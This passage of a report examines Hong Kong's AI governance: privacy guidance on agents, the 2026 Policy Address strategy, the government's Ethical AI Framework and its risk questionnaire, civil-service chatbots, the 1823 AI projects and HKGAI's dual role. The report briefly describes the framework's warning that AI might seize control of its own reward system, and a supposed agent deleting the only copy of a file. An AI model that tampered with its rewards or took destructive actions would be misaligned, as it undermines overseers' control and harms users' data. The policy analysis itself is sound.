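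The law firm Reed Smith calls the guidance a "step-change" in what the regulator expects of organisations that use agents. It is only guidance, but the regulator that wrote it, unlike the DPO, enforces a statute. The same press release describes three enforcement cases, none involving AI, in which domestic helpers had given lenders their employers' names, addresses and telephone numbers without the employers' consent. The Commissioner found that the helpers had broken the rule against using personal data for an unrelated new purpose, and sent them warning letters. A company whose agent did the same with customers' data could break the same rule, and blaming the software would be a poor defence. Warning letters are a mild sanction, though, and might not worry a large company much.

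The regulator also drew on security guidelines for AI agents that China's national cybersecurity standards committee had published a month earlier. This is clearer evidence of Mainland influence on Hong Kong's AI advice than the standards in the Guideline's reference list.

### The 2026 Policy Address

Chief Executive John Lee announced a seven-part strategy for AI risk in his annual Policy Address on 16 September 2026. At the press conference that day, he said the Digital Policy Office would set conditions for AI products the government buys. Lam explained the three parts in which his department has a major role, all of which could lead to legislation.

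| Subject | Who is working on it | Stage in September 2026 | What could become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes committed with AI | The Law Reform Commission's sub-committee on cybercrime | Reviewing existing law; public consultation to follow | Measures against deepfake pornography and online fraud |
| Protection of minors | A new task force on children's use of social media, under Lam's working group | Newly announced | Measures on social media, including children's interactions with AI |
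| Accidents caused by AI products | Lam's working group | Due to check whether current law is adequate | Rules on liability |

The work on crime is the furthest along because an existing body is already reviewing the law and has a definite next step. But the sub-committee still has to consult the public, and the government will wait for the Law Reform Commission's recommendations before it works on legislation. On minors, the task force has yet to decide whether a more targeted response is needed, and administrative measures might be enough.

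The liability review matters most for questions the Guideline leaves open. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, the developer, the company that adapted the software and the shop that operates the robot can each blame the others, and the pedestrian may be unable to prove which was careless. A statute could settle in advance who pays. Lam's group is looking at accidents and damage caused by AI products, but it is unclear whether this includes harm from a false statement, such as a quotation invented by a chatbot.

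Other parts of the strategy are less likely to produce new law. One is research into the effects of AI on employment, according to *AI風險管治工作組首次會議召開* (陳, 2026), which reports on the first meeting of a second working group in November. This group is separate from Lam's, coordinates all seven parts, and is chaired by Chan Kwok-ki, the Chief Secretary for Administration. According to Eastmoney's *香港召开AI风险管治统筹工作组首次会议* (2026), the group will direct bureaux and departments as they review AI risks and will study possible systems of rules. Chan ranks above the heads of the bureaux, so he can press them for results as the Commissioner for Digital Policy cannot.

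On 30 November, after a series of cyberattacks and data breaches, the government announced 18 measures, including tougher privacy rules, according to Human Resources Online's *Hong Kong steps up cyber defences with free AI-powered security scans*. The measures are not specifically about AI, but stricter privacy rules could give AI companies a better reason to be careful than another revision of the Guideline would.

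## How the government governs and uses AI in its own work

Under the Ethical AI Framework, a government department starting an AI project fills in a questionnaire, and committees can stop the project. This procedure is much more specific than the Guideline's advice to companies.

### Dates and revisions

The Digital Policy Office's Guideline dates the framework to 2021, while other accounts give 2022. The framework's table of revisions starts with version 1.1 in June 2023, so it does not show when the first version appeared. Both years could be right, because the Office's predecessor developed the framework for internal use and the edition for other organisations may have come out later.

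The 2023 and 2024 updates were small, mostly adding new references and the office's new name. Version 2.0, from December 2025, revised all five main sections. The published edition leaves out terms specific to the government, so the copy that departments use may differ in detail.

The Digital Policy Office's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework Quick Reference Guide* (2024), an older summary, included the AI supplier in its definition of accountability as an example of a party that might be accountable. Version 2.0 drops the example from the definition, which might make it a little harder for a department to blame its supplier. Version 2.0 still has an obvious mistake in its overview of practices, which describes organisational strategy with the definition of transparency, copied almost word for word.

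Version 2.0 also lists 26 Chinese national standards as references. More than half are numbered 2025, and the previous revision was in July 2024, so the DPO must have added them in December. They include the three Mainland standards in the Guideline's reference list, which makes it more likely that the Guideline's entries were also added in December.

### The twelve principles

The Digital Policy Office sets out twelve principles for every AI project. Two of them, "transparency and explainability" and "reliability, robustness and security", come first because the others depend on them. For example, nobody can verify that a system treats people fairly if it gives inconsistent results.

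The other ten are fairness, diversity and inclusion, human oversight, lawfulness and compliance, data privacy, safety, accountability, beneficial AI, cooperation and openness, and sustainability and just transition. Some are so broad that almost any project would meet them, such as the principle that AI development should promote the common good. Data privacy is much more exact because it restates the rules of the privacy ordinance. Human oversight calls for more human intervention where the ethical issues are more severe.

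In its discussion of safety, the DPO warns of a risk that is unusual in a manual for civil servants, that AI applications might try to take control of their own reward systems, the signals used to score a model's performance during training.

### Practices at each stage

The framework divides a project into six stages.

| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Project strategy | Write an AI strategy that includes the principles; check the relevant laws and standards |
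| Project planning | Choose projects that serve a defined goal; assign responsibilities |
| Project ecosystem | Plan which technology to buy; check suppliers' tools and data against the principles |
| Project development | Decide how much human intervention the system needs; check the data; protect personal information; test for bias |
| System deployment | Test the whole system; prepare for failure; keep records that make results traceable |
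| System operation and monitoring | Watch for falling accuracy; support users; review the system when laws change |

The advice on deployment is good. The team should assume that the system will fail and work out beforehand how to limit the damage. Monitoring matters because a model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. For example, a model trained in 2024 to sort complaints may do badly when people start complaining about a new policy.

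Much of the technical advice fits predictive models better than chatbots. The DPO defines AI as analysis that uses large amounts of data to find correlations and make predictions. It also suggests how to split data between training and testing, but a department that uses a ready-made language model usually has no training data to split.

### Who reviews a project

The framework has three levels of responsibility, which the DPO calls lines of defence. The project team builds the system and assesses its risks. A Project Steering Committee and a Project Assurance Team set the acceptance criteria, review the assessment and sign off the system before delivery. The organisation's IT Board must also endorse high-risk projects before work begins. If there is no IT Board, the chief information officer does this.

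An organisation can also set up an Ethical AI Committee with outside advisers on subjects such as law, ethics and security. The DPO suggests one for large, high-profile projects that people may challenge on ethical grounds, but does not require one. Staff should contact the Privacy Commissioner "as appropriate" about high-risk projects with possible privacy problems. A high-risk project can therefore go ahead without any outside review.

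### The AI Assessment, step by step

The AI Assessment is a questionnaire with eight screening questions and 58 main ones. The project team fills it in, starting when it first proposes the project. It begins with the screening questions, and a single "yes" makes the project high-risk:

- Is the system in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation?
- Is it the first use of AI in a particular social field in Hong Kong?
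- Does it have a high degree of autonomy, work in a complex environment or critical information infrastructure, and make automated decisions with significant effects on people or organisations? This counts only if all three parts are true.
- Does it use sensitive personal data, such as health records or political opinions?
- Does it make complex decisions?
- Does it systematically observe or monitor people?
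- Does it evaluate or score individuals?
- Does it process personal data on a large scale or combine data sets?

The threshold is low. The DPO's examples of projects open to public scrutiny even include street lighting that adapts to the weather.

The questions also lead to a different risk rating for recruitment tools than the Guideline's. A department that used AI to rank job applicants' CVs would be scoring individuals, so its project would be high-risk and need the IT Board's endorsement. The Guideline, from the same office, puts recruitment tools in the limited-risk tier. The framework's rating is better because it depends on what the software does to people.

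Email Extraction illustrates how the rest works. The DPO announced this tool in August 2026 for 1823, the government's enquiry and complaint service. A language model will read emails from the public and copy details on specific topics into the case management system. The announcement does not give the project's risk class. It would probably be high-risk, since complaints often contain names and addresses and 1823 handled over 7.5 million enquiries and complaints in 2025, though not all by email.

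At the proposal stage, the team would describe the tool's purpose, the people it affects, its expected benefits and its possible harms. The team would also name whoever has final authority over the system. One question covers discrimination on many grounds, including age.

During design, the team would answer questions about data, human involvement and whether it can explain the tool's output simply. It would also compare the tool with more manual alternatives. If it planned to use another organisation's model, it would have to answer the questions on third parties before buying anything. If a supplier refuses to provide documentation, the department can accept the risk or use the model only for less risky internal work.

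Before launch, the team would report how well the tool performed in tests and how staff would deal with an incident. The DPO suggests a "stop button" or another safe way to abort an operation. The team would also update its earlier answers to reflect any problems found in a pilot, such as the model often copying the wrong address.

After launch, a maintenance team would update the assessment every year and whenever the system changed significantly. The team would report serious problems to a maintenance board and, if necessary, to the IT Board.

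### When a team finds a risk

If a team has not followed a recommended practice and finds a possible harm, it can either propose a way to reduce the harm or explain in writing why the project should continue anyway. The steering committee and assurance team then decide whether the project can proceed. For example, if nobody has tested for bias, they can require a test first or let the project continue without one.

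This flexibility is useful because many risks are small. It also means no type of project is forbidden in advance, whereas the Guideline has a tier of uses that nobody should develop. A committee under pressure to deliver a system could accept a weak excuse.

The screening has a similar weakness. The project manager verifies the answers that determine whether a project is high-risk, but has a reason to accept a "no", since a "yes" means more work and another body to satisfy. The committee later reviews the assessment and could discover a false "no", but only if someone questions the answer.

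The procedure requires teams to keep a copy of the assessment at each of the four reviews, but it has no step for publishing one. Unless a department chooses to release its assessments, the public cannot find out which projects were high-risk or why a committee approved them. The team must describe how it will explain to outsiders its use of technology and data, but the explanation could be a short notice on a website.

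### The AI Adoption Guide

A presentation by the Digital Policy Office (2025) that September included the AI Adoption Guide, which is for departments taking up AI tools, in its list of guidance. Two months later, Tony Wong, then the Commissioner, named the guide, the framework and the Guideline as ways to strengthen risk management, according to the office.

Besides its checklist and prompt tips, the guide contains measures to help departments adopt AI, according to the Social Welfare Department. The aim is to increase productivity and improve public services while using the technology safely. The department's description does not list the checklist items or give the advice on prompts. It also does not mention limits on public chatbots or classified data, which civil servants most need to know about when using AI with confidential documents.

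An older set of rules deals with risks similar to those of public chatbots. In October 2024 the Digital Policy Office (2024) said it had reminded departments about personal webmail, public cloud storage and instant messaging on computers connected to the government's internal network. It considered these services a security risk that departments must manage.

### From a ban on ChatGPT to HKChat

The government was cautious about generative AI at first. Soon after ChatGPT became popular, a minister cited its limited availability in Hong Kong and its possible risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *No plans to let Hong Kong officials use ChatGPT, minister says*.

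OpenAI tightened its block on users in Hong Kong and the Mainland in 2024. Within days, Yiu reported in the same newspaper, Sun Dong announced that government departments would use a local alternative. It was a document assistant for civil servants, meant mainly for clerical work. The government tested it that year. Sun called it the "Hong Kong version of ChatGPT" and said the public would eventually get it too.

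By February 2025, more than 70 departments were testing HKGAI's document assistant HKPilot and related tools. HKGAI also had a new chatbot for departments, HKGAI V1. According to Liu, in *Hong Kong government to use local ChatGPT-style AI tool powered by DeepSeek*, the chatbot used a model from the Mainland company DeepSeek. It was therefore only partly local, and its quality and safety depended to some extent on DeepSeek.

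HKGAI's later chatbot, HKChat, is meant to handle the city's written languages, Chinese and English, and its spoken ones, Cantonese, Mandarin and English. Reports in April 2026 said about 40,000 civil servants were using it. That figure may include people who tried it only once, and it does not measure how often civil servants use HKChat or whether it improves their work.

In July 2026, the Digital Policy Office extended AI use to more sensitive documents by running HKGAI's document tools on a private cloud reserved for the government. Departments can use the tools to write, translate, search and draft minutes, including with confidential material, though the announcement does not specify which security classifications this covers. The private cloud reduces the risk that an outside company will store the text, but the model can still mistranslate a sentence or leave an objection out of the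 minutes.

### The Efficacy Enhancement Team and 1823

The government has also set up an AI Efficacy Enhancement Team, led by Deputy Chief Secretary for Administration Cheuk Wing-hing, to change how departments work rather than just give civil servants a chatbot. The Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau promised the team technical advice and a set of AI tools for data analysis, customer service and documents in *Key initiatives relating to Promoting AI use in public services under ITIB* (2025).

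By August 2026 the team had a first batch of 30 projects, which 13 departments were due to introduce in 2026 and 2027, according to the Digital Policy Office's *DPO hosted exchange session on "'AI+' Civil Service"*. The team wants to shorten waits for government services, vet applications and handle complaints faster, and reduce paperwork. At the session, companies including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Huawei discussed how to move AI projects from successful trials into practical use.

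Four of the team's projects are for 1823. The service already had a chatbot, which began in 2019 and, according to the Digital Policy Office (2025), expanded fully in 2024. The new projects are mainly for the service's staff, and the DPO expected to launch all four by the end of 2026.

| Project | What it does | Projected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Call Assistant | Transcribes calls on specific topics and drafts case summaries | 15 per cent less work time after calls |
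| Email Extraction | Copies case details from emails into the management system | 30 per cent less time on manual data entry |
| Prioritisation of Departments' Replies | Identifies cases that need priority | A few hours instead of two days to identify them |
| Dashboard | Combines data on cases about people's livelihood and refers problems to departments | No figure given |

The figures of 15 and 30 per cent are projections that the DPO published before the tools were in use. The 15 per cent applies to the time an operator spends writing up a call, not to the call itself, so if the write-up takes four minutes, the saving is 36 seconds. The DPO did not publish how long the tasks take now, which outsiders would need to know to check the result.

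A fair test would compare similar cases with and without the tools, include the time staff spend correcting mistakes, and measure accuracy. Email Extraction could save 30 per cent of data entry time and still make the service worse if it sent complaints to the wrong department.

### Agents and purchases

The DPO planned to start piloting AI agents inside the government in the fourth quarter of 2026 and promised a "prudent and progressive" approach. The agents are supposed to handle standardised, repetitive administrative tasks so that staff can spend more time on work that needs professional judgement. The DPO is also developing an assistant for iAM Smart, the government's digital identity app, which will answer the public's questions and link to services.

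The AI Assessment can miss some dangers of agents. An agent that tidies shared folders might be highly autonomous, but the question about autonomy would not make it high-risk because it makes no decisions with significant effects on people. It could still delete the only copy of a file. If it had access to personnel records, the questions about personal data would probably flag it. A department should therefore consider what an agent can do as well as its task.

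The Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (2026) has a more suitable checklist in its guidance on agents, published two days before the DPO announced the pilot. The Office advises organisations to choose agents with built-in safeguards, reject those with plainly unreasonable security risks and check that installation files are genuine. The pilot was due to start before the government's guideline on agent security, which is expected in 2027, although departments already have internal security rules.

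John Lee announced in September 2026 that the Digital Policy Office would also demand strict declarations to ensure that products from outside suppliers meet the government's requirements. If this works well, the office could become a model for other buyers, because Lee said the government would share its experience in a more standardised form.

The declarations could be useful if they are specific. For example, a seller might have to state where it stores data and which tests the product has passed, and a false statement could then give the government grounds for a legal claim. A general promise that the product is safe would add little. Lee did not explain what sellers must declare or who will check it.

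### HKGAI as author and supplier

HKGAI drafted the Guideline and also supplies the government with HKPilot, HKChat and other tools, so people may use HKGAI's advice to judge its own products. The government also has a conflict of interest because it funds HKGAI, promotes its tools and would be embarrassed if they failed.

There are some safeguards. The DPO had the final say on the Guideline's text. The Ethical AI Framework predates HKGAI, so the centre did not write the original rules for its government customers. The framework's questions about third parties also give departments a reason to demand documentation from HKGAI and ask it to report weaknesses.

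These safeguards depend on officials being willing to criticise a supplier that their government supports. The Digital Policy Office's account of how it commissioned the Guideline does not mention a rule on conflicts of interest. The new declarations may not cover tools from a publicly funded centre, because Lee spoke of products the government buys, and it is unclear whether such tools count as purchases. The simplest remedy would be to have outside experts test HKGAI's tools and publish the results. The framework already allows departments to appoint such experts to an Ethical AI Committee.
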